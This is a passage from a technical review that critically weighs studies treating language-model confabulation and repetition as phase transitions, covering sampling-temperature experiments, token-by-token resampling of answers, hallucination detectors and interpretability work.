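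None of the models in the February and July tests is an assistant. Johnson and Huo argue that the results carry over because GPT-2 has the same basic design as the Llama, Gemma and Phi models that run on phones today. They also find that patterns in a Center for Countering Digital Hate study of ChatGPT-4o fit the formula, though they had no access to that model's vectors.

The shared design is a good reason to expect the same kind of competition between outputs, but not to expect the same output to win. Training a model as an assistant changes how it answers questions like the one in this test, and Johnson and Huo think such training can make the desired basin permanent for particular subjects. So by their theory, a base model may tip on the flat-Earth question while an assistant built from it never does.

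Anyone can download an openly released assistant and read its vectors, so the experiment would be straightforward. Assistants would also suit the formula better, because they tend to give several correct sentences before an error, and delayed tips are what the test needs most. About 40 unrelated questions would give a good chance of distinguishing a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time from a simple rule that is right 72 per cent of the time.

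## Experiments that vary the sampling temperature

Johnson and Huo tested their formula with greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a sampling temperature of zero. Other physicists have generated thousands of texts with models at a range of temperatures, looking for one at which the text changes abruptly. Almost all of this work concerns repetition and disorder. Separate studies measure how temperature affects factual accuracy, and their results look quite different.

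### Why temperature invites the comparison

At sampling temperature $T$, a token with score $z$ has a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. This is the Boltzmann distribution for a state of energy $-z$. At low temperatures, a model tends to produce repetitive text, which resembles the regular pattern of a crystal. At high temperatures, it produces gibberish, which resembles the disorder of a gas.

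Sampling from a language model matches the Boltzmann distribution for only one token at a time. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) stress that the Boltzmann distribution gives fixed probabilities to whole states, whereas a language model draws each token given the ones before it. These can lead to different results. For example, if a model starts with the word X 60 per cent of the time and then chooses evenly between two endings, and otherwise starts with Y, which has only one ending, the three possible texts have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole texts would favour the text with Y, but lowering it for each choice separately favours X, the likelier first word. Generated text is therefore not a system in thermal equilibrium, and results about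 equilibrium don't automatically carry over.

At a continuous phase transition, fluctuations grow without limit as the system gets larger, and correlations between distant parts fade as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. A correlation proportional to the distance to the power −0.2 shrinks by a factor of 2.5 between 10 words and 1,000, while one that shrinks by that factor every ten words is negligible long before 1,000. Because every finite system changes smoothly, physicists also check that the change gets sharper as the system grows. For generated text, the size of the system is the length of the text, and using a model with more parameters is more like switching to a different material than taking a larger sample.

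### The search for a critical temperature

Nakaishi and colleagues carried out the most thorough search. They generated 10,000 texts with Pythia-160M at each temperature and length, and replaced each word with one of 18 part-of-speech tags. Then they measured how the correlation between proper nouns at two positions changes with the distance between them. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levels off at a positive value, as it does in an ordered magnet. At 1 it decays as a power law, and at 1.6 it decays faster.

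Their main evidence is a quantity that adds up the correlations over a text of $N$ tags:

$$\tau = N\left(\mathbb{E}[m^2] - \mathbb{E}[m]^2\right)$$

Here $m$ is the share of proper nouns in a text. If distant parts of a text are nearly independent, the variance of $m$ shrinks like $1/N$ and $\tau$ approaches a constant. Below a temperature of about 1, $\tau$ instead grows in proportion to $N$. Differences between texts don't average out, presumably because some texts get stuck in loops full of names and others in loops with none. Nakaishi and colleagues found the same in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages. The effect is absent at the start of training and appears after about 100 steps.

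They conclude that natural language is at a critical point, partly because the model's predictions match human text best at a temperature of 1. That part of the argument is weak because training fits the model to human text at that temperature, so the best match should occur there whether or not language is at a critical point.

Three other studies used newer models. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) treated token vectors as spins and measured an "energy" that is low when the vectors in a text are alike. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) looked for periodic patterns in long continuations that two small models wrote from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a susceptibility, which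 is large when the sum of a text's token vectors varies a lot between texts.

| Study | Models | Change | Critical temperature | Effect of text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | lasting correlations disappear | about 1.0 | $\tau$ keeps growing below 1.0 |
| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | energy curve bends | about 1.2 | one length only, 1,024 tokens |
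| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-Mini | periodic patterns disappear | about 0.8 | power laws end at about 2,000 words |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | susceptibility peaks | about 1.4 | peak settles between 100 and 300 tokens |

The temperatures needn't agree, since the models and measurements differ. Some mark where looping ends and others where nonsense begins. If these happen at different temperatures in the same model, ordinary prose appears across the range between them rather than only at the single critical point that Nakaishi and colleagues propose. Measuring both temperatures in one model would settle this.

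Sun and Haghighat's energy curves bend at the same temperature in all six model sizes. At higher temperatures, energy falls again in models of up to 3 billion parameters but not in those of 7 billion or more. Sun and Haghighat interpret this as a sign that large models are aware of writing nonsense. The evidence for this is weak because the energy is a sum of dot products and each model has its own token vectors. Two models could therefore assign different energies to the same gibberish without either of them recognising it.

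### Whether these are real transitions

The susceptibility peak is the least convincing of the four signs. At a critical point, it should keep growing as the texts get longer. Ruan and colleagues report that it converges and present this as a sign of stability, but it is closer to evidence against a divergence. Their fitted exponent is also only about 0.1, so getting ten times closer to the critical temperature raises the susceptibility by 26 per cent. Mikhaylovskiy raised the temperature in steps of 0.3, and the abrupt change he reports lies between the settings 0.7 and 1.0, where a gradual change would look the same.

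Sharp features can also appear when tokens don't influence one another. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024) found a marked change in a small Pythia model near a temperature of 0.5. They call it a crossover because a model that draws each word by its overall frequency, ignoring the rest of the text, showed a similar change. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similarly misleading result in groups of interacting models, where the growth of one susceptibility peak nearly matched that of a standard magnet by coincidence.

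For example, suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Sampling temperature | Probability of the likely token |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.8% |
| 1.0 | 90% |
| 1.2 | 66% |
| 1.4 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 9% |

The unlikely tokens together become more probable than the likely ones because there are so many of them. A change at a temperature of 1.2 or 1.4 could come largely from this effect, although feedback would probably make the change sharper, since one nonsense word makes the next more likely.

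Power-law correlations are not reliable evidence of a phase transition either. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built an artificial language in which a branching tree generates each text of 1,024 tokens, much as a topic branches into paragraphs and sentences. They could compute every next-token probability exactly, so training error did not affect the results. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature. Doubling the distance between two words adds only about two steps to the path between them through the tree, so the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each doubling, which is what a power law means.

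Neither objection explains away the growth of $\tau$, because neither the word-frequency model nor the artificial language settles into lasting order. A real transition is also possible in principle, since *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports one in a toy language whose symbols affect only their neighbours. But a model with a fixed context window can't have a transition in the strict sense. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so every loop eventually breaks, and the later part of a long enough text no longer depends on how it began. $\tau$ must therefore stop growing at some text length, though that length is possibly astronomical and the limit makes no difference to a reader who stops after a thousand words.

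Nakaishi and colleagues also suggest that their result could be used to put an upper limit on how long text stays natural. Away from the critical point, power-law behaviour should last only up to a certain length, which would set this limit if someone could predict it from the temperature. The prediction would be similar to $n^*$, but for loops or gibberish rather than errors.

### Population inversion in 11 models

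*Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (Johnson, Huo and Li, August 2026) analyzes 12,000 continuations, each up to 300 tokens long, of five prompts. Four sizes of GPT-2, six sizes of Pythia, and Llama-3.1-70B generated the texts. A program compared the sentences within each text and sorted the text into one of six classes, from "frozen" to "noisy", which the researchers then merged into a repetitive group and a "complex/noisy" group. The complex/noisy share, $q$, rose above one half in every model, at temperatures between 0.425 and 0.562. At a temperature of 1, it averaged 0.932.

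This result is useful because the largest model has more than 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. It also makes it more likely that the earlier tests of the tipping formula, which ran GPT-2 and Pythia models at temperature zero, often counted loops as undesired output.

The crossing temperature is an average over five prompts, not a fixed property of a model. On one of the prompts, Llama's output stayed mostly frozen up to a temperature of 0.8. Johnson and colleagues report that a little randomness made the output on that prompt more orderly than near-greedy decoding did.

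The weak part of the study is its thermodynamics. Johnson and colleagues define the entropy of the split between the two groups as

$$S_2 = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

and report that it rises to a maximum at the crossing and then falls. It has to, because this expression is largest at $q = 1/2$ whatever the groups are. A tray of hatching eggs passes through the same maximum when half of them have hatched. Their effective inverse temperature, $\ln[(1-q)/q]$, likewise changes sign at one half by definition.

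They contrast the fall with ordinary systems, in which heating increases entropy. But $S_2$ leaves out the variety within each group. The full entropy of the texts is

$$S = S_2 + (1-q)\,S_{\text{repetitive}} + q\,S_{\text{noisy}}$$

and $S_2$ never exceeds 0.69. If each of 300 tokens in a noisy text were a choice between just two equally likely words, $S_{\text{noisy}}$ would be about 208. The full entropy therefore almost certainly keeps rising. "Population inversion" is a misleading name too. In a laser it means that a high-energy state holds more atoms than a low-energy one, which can't happen in equilibrium at a positive temperature. A group with vastly more states can hold most of the population at an ordinary temperature, which is roughly why ice melts.

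### A hidden coordinate for repetition

In the stronger part of the study, Johnson and colleagues examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-70B. For a single prompt, they generated ten training texts and ten test texts at each of 14 temperatures, and scored repetition as the fraction of repeated four-word sequences. They averaged the model's internal states separately over the most and least repetitive quarters of the training texts, and took the direction from the least repetitive average to the most repetitive one. The hidden coordinate $x_n$ is the position of the current state along this direction.

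On the 140 test texts, which were not used to define the coordinate $x_n$, its average had a rank correlation of 0.933 with repetition, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order. Much of this correlation reflects temperature, which affects both. After the researchers subtracted the average at each temperature, the correlation was 0.565, so the coordinate also tracks differences in repetition between texts written at the same temperature.

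The researchers also pushed the internal state along this direction while the model was writing. At a temperature of 1, the strongest push raised the repetition score by 0.255, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.097 to 0.433. Averaged over all the settings, each unit of push added 0.056. This is evidence that the direction influences repetition, which a correlation alone couldn't provide. (Other researchers have traced repetition to particular neurons and circuits.)

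This may not be a true prediction, because the average of $x_n$ covers nearly the whole text, including any part that already repeats, so it may only detect a loop that has already started. A forecast would use only an early part of the text, such as the first 50 tokens, to predict repetition in the rest. The experiment is also limited by its use of a single prompt. If Llama tends to get stuck on the same few phrases after that prompt, the direction may partly represent those phrases. Testing other prompts would show whether it does.

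Johnson and colleagues also propose an equation for how the coordinate changes from one token to the next:

$$x_{n+1} \simeq a + b\,x_n - c\,x_n^3 + \kappa\,x_{n-1} + \eta_n$$

The $\kappa$ term represents a short memory and $\eta_n$ is noise. The cubic term matters most for tipping because it allows two stable values with a jump between them, whereas a linear equation has only one. Including $x_{n-1}$ as memory improved predictions at all 14 temperatures, by a median of 4.6 per cent. But among equations without memory, linear and curved versions predicted about equally well, so the data give no clear sign of the curve that a tipping point would require.

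Pushes in four control directions also changed repetition. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and temperature, the change in repetition had a correlation of 0.842 with the later change in $x_n$, but only 0.199 with the immediate change. The strong correlation would be expected of any good measure of repetition. The weak one means that the immediate change in $x_n$ poorly predicts how repetition in the text will change.

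The experiment measures repetition and does not test factual accuracy. The same method would work with a score for accuracy, and that experiment would bear much more directly on confabulation.

### Factual errors at different temperatures

If confabulation were a phase, as looping might be, the rate of factual errors should shift to a different level at some temperature. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show no general shift of this kind between temperatures of 0 and 1.

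*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a study by the company Kamiwaza AI, reports the largest set of these experiments, which tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig generated the documents from a database, so he knew every correct answer, and he included questions about things the documents never mention. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's overall accuracy at its best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points.

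Roig also reports that fabrication was lowest at a temperature above zero in 53 per cent of 90 comparisons, and concludes that a temperature of zero can make hallucination worse. But three of the four settings were above zero. If temperature made no difference and all the settings were equally noisy, one of those three would come out best about 75 per cent of the time. The 53 per cent result is therefore no evidence that randomness reduces fabrication.

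Endless loops became much less common at higher temperatures in the same experiments. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14 per cent of its answers at temperature 0, 11 per cent at 0.4, 6 per cent at 0.7 and 2 per cent at 1. In GLM 4.7, with 200,000 tokens, the rate fell 48-fold between 0 and 1. Temperature strongly affects looping but has little effect on how often models invent answers, which is good evidence that the two are separate failures.

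Smaller studies also mostly found that temperature had little effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four recent open models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in each. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), similarity to the reference answers varied by at most 0.02 for most models, but for Falcon-7B it fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) found slightly fewer errors per document at higher temperatures with GPT-4.1-nano, but the difference was well within the noise. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), however, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factual as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

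Most of these studies tried only two to four temperatures, but that can't explain why they found no jump in the error rate. A lasting jump would still produce a difference in error rate between the temperatures tested on either side of it.

Accuracy does fall at temperatures above 1. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2 in five models and found that accuracy fell steadily, by more than 60 per cent in some of the smaller ones. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy could only fall. The curves show no sudden drop, despite the "collapse" in the title, as one would expect if unlikely tokens gradually become more probable.

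*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature at which performance changes markedly, which it calls the "mutation temperature", rises with model size. The researchers tested 12 models on six abilities, such as translation and summarization, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. The summarization scores of the large models varied by at most 4 per cent, and those of the small ones by up to 154 per cent. None of the six tests measures factual recall directly.

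The most abrupt losses of accuracy came from changes in the task. In Roig's data, GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7 per cent of the trap questions with 32,000 tokens of documents, 14 per cent with 128,000 and 72 per cent with 200,000. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, kept the temperature at 0 and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 puzzles that required tracking rooms, containers and objects. It solved every puzzle with five things to track and none with 20 or more. Despite their title, Song and Cai don't claim a phase transition in the strict sense. Both results compare tasks of different sizes, so they don't show whether a single answer goes wrong at a predictable point.

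## Measurements of when an answer goes wrong

The temperature experiments compared whole texts written at different settings, but the tipping formula describes a change partway through a single answer, so a test has to find when that change happens. Finding the first false word is no evidence of a tipping point, because every answer with a false statement has one. Tracking the chance that the answer will end up wrong is more informative. That chance could climb slowly over several correct sentences, jump at a single word, or be high before the model has written anything.

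### Resampling an answer from every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured these odds by having a model finish the same answer many times from different places. They first had GPT-3.5 write an answer with greedy decoding, and then went through it token by token. At each position they took every next token with a probability of at least 5 per cent and had the model complete the answer 30 times from there, now with random sampling. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion. The result is the outcome distribution $o_t$, the probability of each possible final answer given the text before token $t$:

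$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\, o_{t,w}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the model writes $w$ next, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers if it does.

To find sudden changes, the researchers tracked how far $o_t$ had moved from its starting point and fitted straight segments to the curve. An answer counted as having a change point if the evidence for at least one break outweighed the evidence for none by more than 9 to 1. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so the samples were small, around 30 questions for most tasks.

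| Task | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Short stories with one of two set endings (StoryCloze) | 7% |
| Keeping track of a coin (CoinFlip) | 0% |

In one HotpotQA answer, a confabulation began at an identifiable token. GPT-3.5 was asked about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, then became by far the most likely answer, and the model named her. Other shifts happened at tokens that seem unimportant. In one maths problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

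The percentages in the table are not rates of confabulation, because a change point can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the stories have no right answer. In most answers without a change point, the model favoured one outcome throughout, so if such an answer was wrong, it was wrong from the start.

The Mia Sara case supports a sudden shift, but not the mechanism in Johnson and Huo's formula. In the ABBBD example, each good output brings the bad one closer. In the Mia Sara case, the odds stayed stable until the model had to name the actress. This was the first step of its reasoning, so there was no earlier run of correct statements to cause the shift.

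The equation for $o_t$ also shows that random sampling limits forecasts, because the current odds are the average of the odds after the next token. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of ending up right, and the next name it writes will determine whether it does. The odds will rise to 100 per cent in six cases out of ten and fall to zero in the other four. A program could warn that the outcome is about to be decided, but it could not predict whether the answer will be right.

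### Newer models and larger samples

With only 30 completions, much of the movement in $o_t$ could be chance. If the true probability of an answer is 50 per cent, an estimate from 30 completions has a standard error of 9 points, and two neighbouring estimates would typically differ by about 10 points even if nothing had changed. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore repeated the analysis with 200 completions per branch, and with 1,000 for two questions. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. (Silico, an AI agent made by the company Goodfire, did the research and drafted the paper under human direction.)

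Most of the jitter disappeared. Differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly with the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would. This left long stretches in which the odds were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp forks. In the analysis of the largest forks, 21 questions had a step at which at least 20 per cent of the probability moved to a different answer. Chance would rarely produce a step that large with 200 completions.

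This is the best evidence that single answers can change course abruptly. It covers only fairly short answers with a fixed set of options, and the method tracks which option the model chooses, not whether its statements are true.

A model also doesn't always stay in an error once it has made one. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long chain of reasoning by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 16 completions sampled at each line break. In the first quarter of the chain, the model repeatedly made and corrected errors in an area calculation, and the chance of a correct final answer swung between 0.62 and 1.00. After that it stayed at 1. Because this is a single chain that ended well, it can't show how often such corrections succeed.

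Resampling takes far too much compute to serve as an alarm, so researchers have looked for signs of a fork that are easier to compute. One candidate is a jump in entropy, which here measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. On maths problems, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) found that completions from the largest entropy jumps gave about 1.36 times as many distinct answers as completions from the smallest, a real but modest difference. In the OLMo chain, six of the ten places flagged by entropy were in the settled part, where only the wording was still uncertain. Entropy also rises at the fork itself, so it can't give the warning several sentences ahead that $n^*$ is supposed to provide.

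*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes another method that needs little compute, which cuts off the reasoning after each step and makes the model answer immediately. This measures the model's current answer, whereas resampling measures the answer it would reach if it kept reasoning. The two can differ whenever the model would have corrected itself.

### Errors that lead to more errors

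One false statement can also lead to more. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that models often gave a wrong answer first and then made false claims to justify it. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The Mia Sara answer follows the same pattern, since the model went on to put her in a film she wasn't in.

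Snowballing fits one part of the tipping theory. In the ABBBD example, the first D strengthens D's lead, just as the first false claim makes others more likely. But snowballing doesn't support the theory's more unusual claim that good output leads to the first D.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues that false answers are attractors that a model enters almost immediately. He gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 61 unfinished sentences and sampled 20 completions of each at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two true completions and at least two false ones. For 20 others, none of the completions was correct. These 20 included 11 of the 22 prompts about invented things, such as the "Treaty of Borgovia", so the model had no correct answer to shift away from on those 11.

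In the 27 mixed cases, Akarlar compared the model's predictions in true and false runs and found that they nearly always separated after the first generated token, which he describes as a discontinuous commitment. However, the prompts make an early split likely. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the first word is the answer. More generally, once two runs have different first words, their next predictions will differ whether or not one run is false. A useful control would be to group the true runs by first word and compare the groups in the same way. In one of his own examples, the "correct" completion first goes along with the claim that the Amazon flows through Europe and only later denies it, which also counts against an early commitment.

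To test for an attractor, Akarlar copied internal states between true and false runs. Putting a false run's state into a true run made the output false in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, while the reverse produced a correct output in at most 33.3 per cent. He concludes that false answers are easy to enter and hard to leave. But when he resampled the same prompts, only 10.4 per cent of the completions were correct, so a disturbed run would often end in a false answer anyway. The experiment did not measure this effect by restarting a true run at the same point without the copied state.

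Akarlar's samples are very small, with 24 trials per setting. He measured the correction rate for a single copy at layer 20 in three sweeps and got 12.5, 20.8 and 29.2 per cent. The rise he reports for longer interventions, from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, is only slightly larger than the spread across those sweeps.

His most useful result for forecasting is that a simple classifier could predict how often the model would go wrong from its internal state at the end of the prompt, before it produced the first word. The predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual error rates. Within each type of prompt the correlation was weak or absent, so the classifier mostly recognised the type, such as a question about something invented. Interpretability researchers have found internal features for known and unknown names that may play a part in this. The classifier can be used to flag a risky answer,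 but not to predict at what point the answer will go wrong.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, formalize the attractor idea. They average a model's internal states over about 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as single words, and define a hallucination basin as a ball around that average. They prove that if every layer in a block pulls states toward the centre, a state that enters the ball stays there. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, and it is harder to show that trained layers do pull states inward. Like the clustering theorems, it describes how states move through the layers, not how the text changes. They report that the basins are clearer for simple factual questions and often overlap for summaries and common misconceptions. Their definition also requires states in the basin to give the same output for every prompt, which fits a stock phrase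 better than a detailed false account of a particular treaty.

### Where in an answer errors fall

*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) reports that, in models that reason about images, false passages were concentrated in the first 20 per cent of the text and usually ran for 50 to 70 tokens. If good output gradually reduced a model's accuracy, errors should instead become more frequent later in an answer.

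The early concentration of first errors may not mean the beginning is especially risky. Suppose every sentence of a 20-sentence answer has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. Of the answers that go wrong, 39 per cent will have their first error in the first four sentences, because answers that have already gone wrong can't have a first error later. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the error rate at each position among answers that were still correct. A rate that rose with each correct sentence would support the tipping theory, and a constant rate would count against it.

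The same study found that entropy jumped by 0.245 on average at the first false token, compared with 0.012 at random positions in correct answers. False content tends to begin at a name, a number or some other detail, where a model has many options even when it gets the detail right. A fairer comparison would use the first token of a correct detail. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) distinguishes the first token of a false passage from the tokens that follow from it. A detector that responds only to the later tokens doesn't forecast the error, because the false passage has already begun.

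Averages over many answers can't show whether individual answers go wrong suddenly. If each answer had a 5 per cent chance per sentence of turning false for good, the share still correct would decline smoothly to about 60 per cent after ten sentences, even though each answer that turned false did so in one step.

### A "potential energy" for false answers

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe confabulation as a phase transition in a model's internal states. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features out of a very large set, here 131,072. For layer $l$ and token $t$, the energy is the squared distance between the features and their average over true answers:

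$$E(l,t) = \left\|\mathrm{SAE}(r_l^t) - \mu_{\text{true}}\right\|^2$$

They call this average the "truth attractor", but they don't test whether anything moves toward it. False answers would almost inevitably have more energy on this definition. The average difference between the two groups is

$$\Delta E = \left\|\mu_{\text{false}}-\mu_{\text{true}}\right\|^2 + \left(\sigma^2_{\text{false}}-\sigma^2_{\text{true}}\right)$$

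where $\sigma^2$ measures how spread out each group is. This is positive unless the false answers are much more alike than the true ones. Answers about music would have a higher energy than answers about sport if somebody measured both from the average sport answer.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the difference was close to zero up to layer 22, grew 20.7-fold between layers 23 and 35, and then levelled off. That growth averages 29 per cent per layer over 12 layers, which is steep but not obviously a jump. Some of this growth could come from the vectors getting longer with depth. This "transition" also runs across the layers, not along the text. The answers were too short to change partway through, averaging 4.9 tokens in one dataset and 1.5 words in the other.

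HalluSAE detects false answers well. Chen and colleagues trained it on most of 1,800 answers from the HaluEval dataset, then tested it on the rest and on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. The scores below are AUC values, the percent chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing gives 50.

| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
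| HalluSAE | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| HaloScope (classifier on internal states) | 84.4 | 78.9 |
| SAPLMA (classifier on internal states) | 79.1 | 64.3 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meaning among sampled answers) | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency among sampled answers) | 63.8 | 63.5 |

The detector would work without the phase transition. It feeds 100 selected features into an ordinary classifier and never calculates the energy of a new answer. The energy only helped to choose the layers. On TriviaQA, choosing features by how much they favour the wrong word over the right one raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.78 across all layers, and using only layers 23 to 35 added another 0.02. On HaluEval, the benefit of choosing layers is unclear because the paper gives both 0.85 and 0.91 for what seems to be the same all-layer version. Chen and colleagues did not test whether changing the features changes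 the errors, whereas Johnson and colleagues did run this kind of test on their hidden coordinate for repetition.

### Drift, locking and chaos

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, looked for a threshold as a prompt gets longer. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and in each of 15 rounds added a snippet of text that was either irrelevant or relevant but partly wrong. They measured hallucination and the drift of internal states in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With irrelevant snippets, the hallucination rate reached 100 per cent by the fifth round in every model.

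That figure probably reflects the scoring more than the models. An answer counted as hallucinated if it failed any of three tests, and containing a name or number that was not in the reference answers was enough. In Falcon3-1B, the answers' word overlap with the references fell from 0.121 after one relevant snippet to 0.060 after three and 0.016 after 15, roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of added text. One would expect this if the scored text included the snippets as well as the answer. Another similarity score was identical to four decimal places in at least five of the models from the ninth round on, which also suggests that much of the scored text was the same.

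Wei and colleagues also report an "attention-locking" threshold, beyond which errors resist correction. They identify it by a plateau at about 0.69 in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between attention with and without the snippets. But this measure can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and it was already at 0.674 or more after one round, so the reported threshold only reflects the measure nearing its maximum. They also give a correlation of −0.66 with how correctable the errors were, but don't explain how they measured correctability.

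In their chaos experiments, Jaca and colleagues came closer to timing a change within one text. They made tiny changes to the vectors of a prompt, let a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model continue with greedy decoding, and compared the result with the text generated from the unchanged prompt. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the internal states sometimes moved closer together. Then the model chose a different token in one text, and the two quickly diverged.

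In textbook chaos, small differences grow exponentially at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, which determines how far ahead one can forecast. Jaca and colleagues couldn't get a robust value for it because the differences grew in jumps. The growth looked much more gradual when they compared the meaning of whole sentences instead of single internal states. How sudden the change appears therefore depends partly on what they measure. The jump comes from the model having to choose one token at each step, as in the ABBBD example.

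Their analysis doesn't score the texts for correctness, so a jump could lead from one correct explanation to another. But it raises a practical problem for a "hard-wired" tipping point. The changes they made were about as small as the rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, so differences in rounding between two computers might be enough to change a greedy answer and the step at which it goes wrong.

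### How right-or-wrong scores create jumps

Song and Cai did test whether success drops suddenly. Besides the puzzles about rooms and containers, they ran their agents (language models that act step by step) in a navigation game and a task that chains software tools together. They counted a drop as a cliff only if success fell by significantly more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring levels of difficulty. They argue that if small errors simply piled up, success should decline gradually.

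That doesn't follow when a task counts as solved only if every step is right. In a task of 40 steps, the most that their agents could take in the main experiment, the chance of success would be the accuracy per step raised to the 40th power, assuming independent errors and no recovery:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 40 right |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 97% | 30% |
| 95% | 13% |
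| 90% | 1.5% |

Lowering accuracy from 99 to 95 per cent cuts the success rate by 54 points. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

Two design choices make a cliff even more likely. The number of things to track doubles from each level to the next, so a fairly gradual decline can fit between two levels. And Song and Cai chose their main environment partly because success there had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels in a pilot test. They did run a finer scan, which put the boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 14 things to track. It was 19 for GPT-4o-mini and 16 for the larger GPT-4o, which doesn't fit their statement that stronger models reach the boundary later.

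Their graded measurements show a more gradual failure. The agent kept a written record of the state of its world, which they compared with the true state. In the puzzles where Haiku failed near the boundary, the record was on average 84 per cent accurate three steps before the first invalid action, then 68, 51 and 39 per cent. Across all environments and both models tested, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 per cent of cases, typically two steps earlier. This gives a short early warning, but calculating it requires knowing the true state of the world.

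Several controls could separate a real jump from one that the scoring creates. Researchers can report a graded score, such as the probability of the correct answer, alongside the right-or-wrong one. They can also measure accuracy per step on short tasks, calculate how often long tasks should succeed if errors are independent, and check whether the observed drop is steeper. For changes within an answer, they need enough completions to rule out sampling noise. *Forking Fast* has enough, and its method would work well for testing the tipping formula. On an open model, researchers could resample after every sentence of an answer and measure the probability of a false statement. If the formula is right, that probability should rise with each correct sentence until the predicted step $n^*$.

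## What mechanistic interpretability finds behind confabulation

Resampling can locate the token at which an answer's odds shift, but it can't identify the cause. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, tries to find that cause. Its best-supported account of confabulation describes a switch between answering and admitting ignorance. On short questions, this switch is usually set before the model writes its first word.

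### How researchers look inside a model

Much of this work looks for features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball or an apology. Researchers find them with sparse autoencoders, like the one that Chen and colleagues used to detect false answers, and label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The label is only a guess, so they test it by changing the feature while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the internal vector $r$. In ablation, they remove the part of $r$ that lies along $d$ (which here has length 1):

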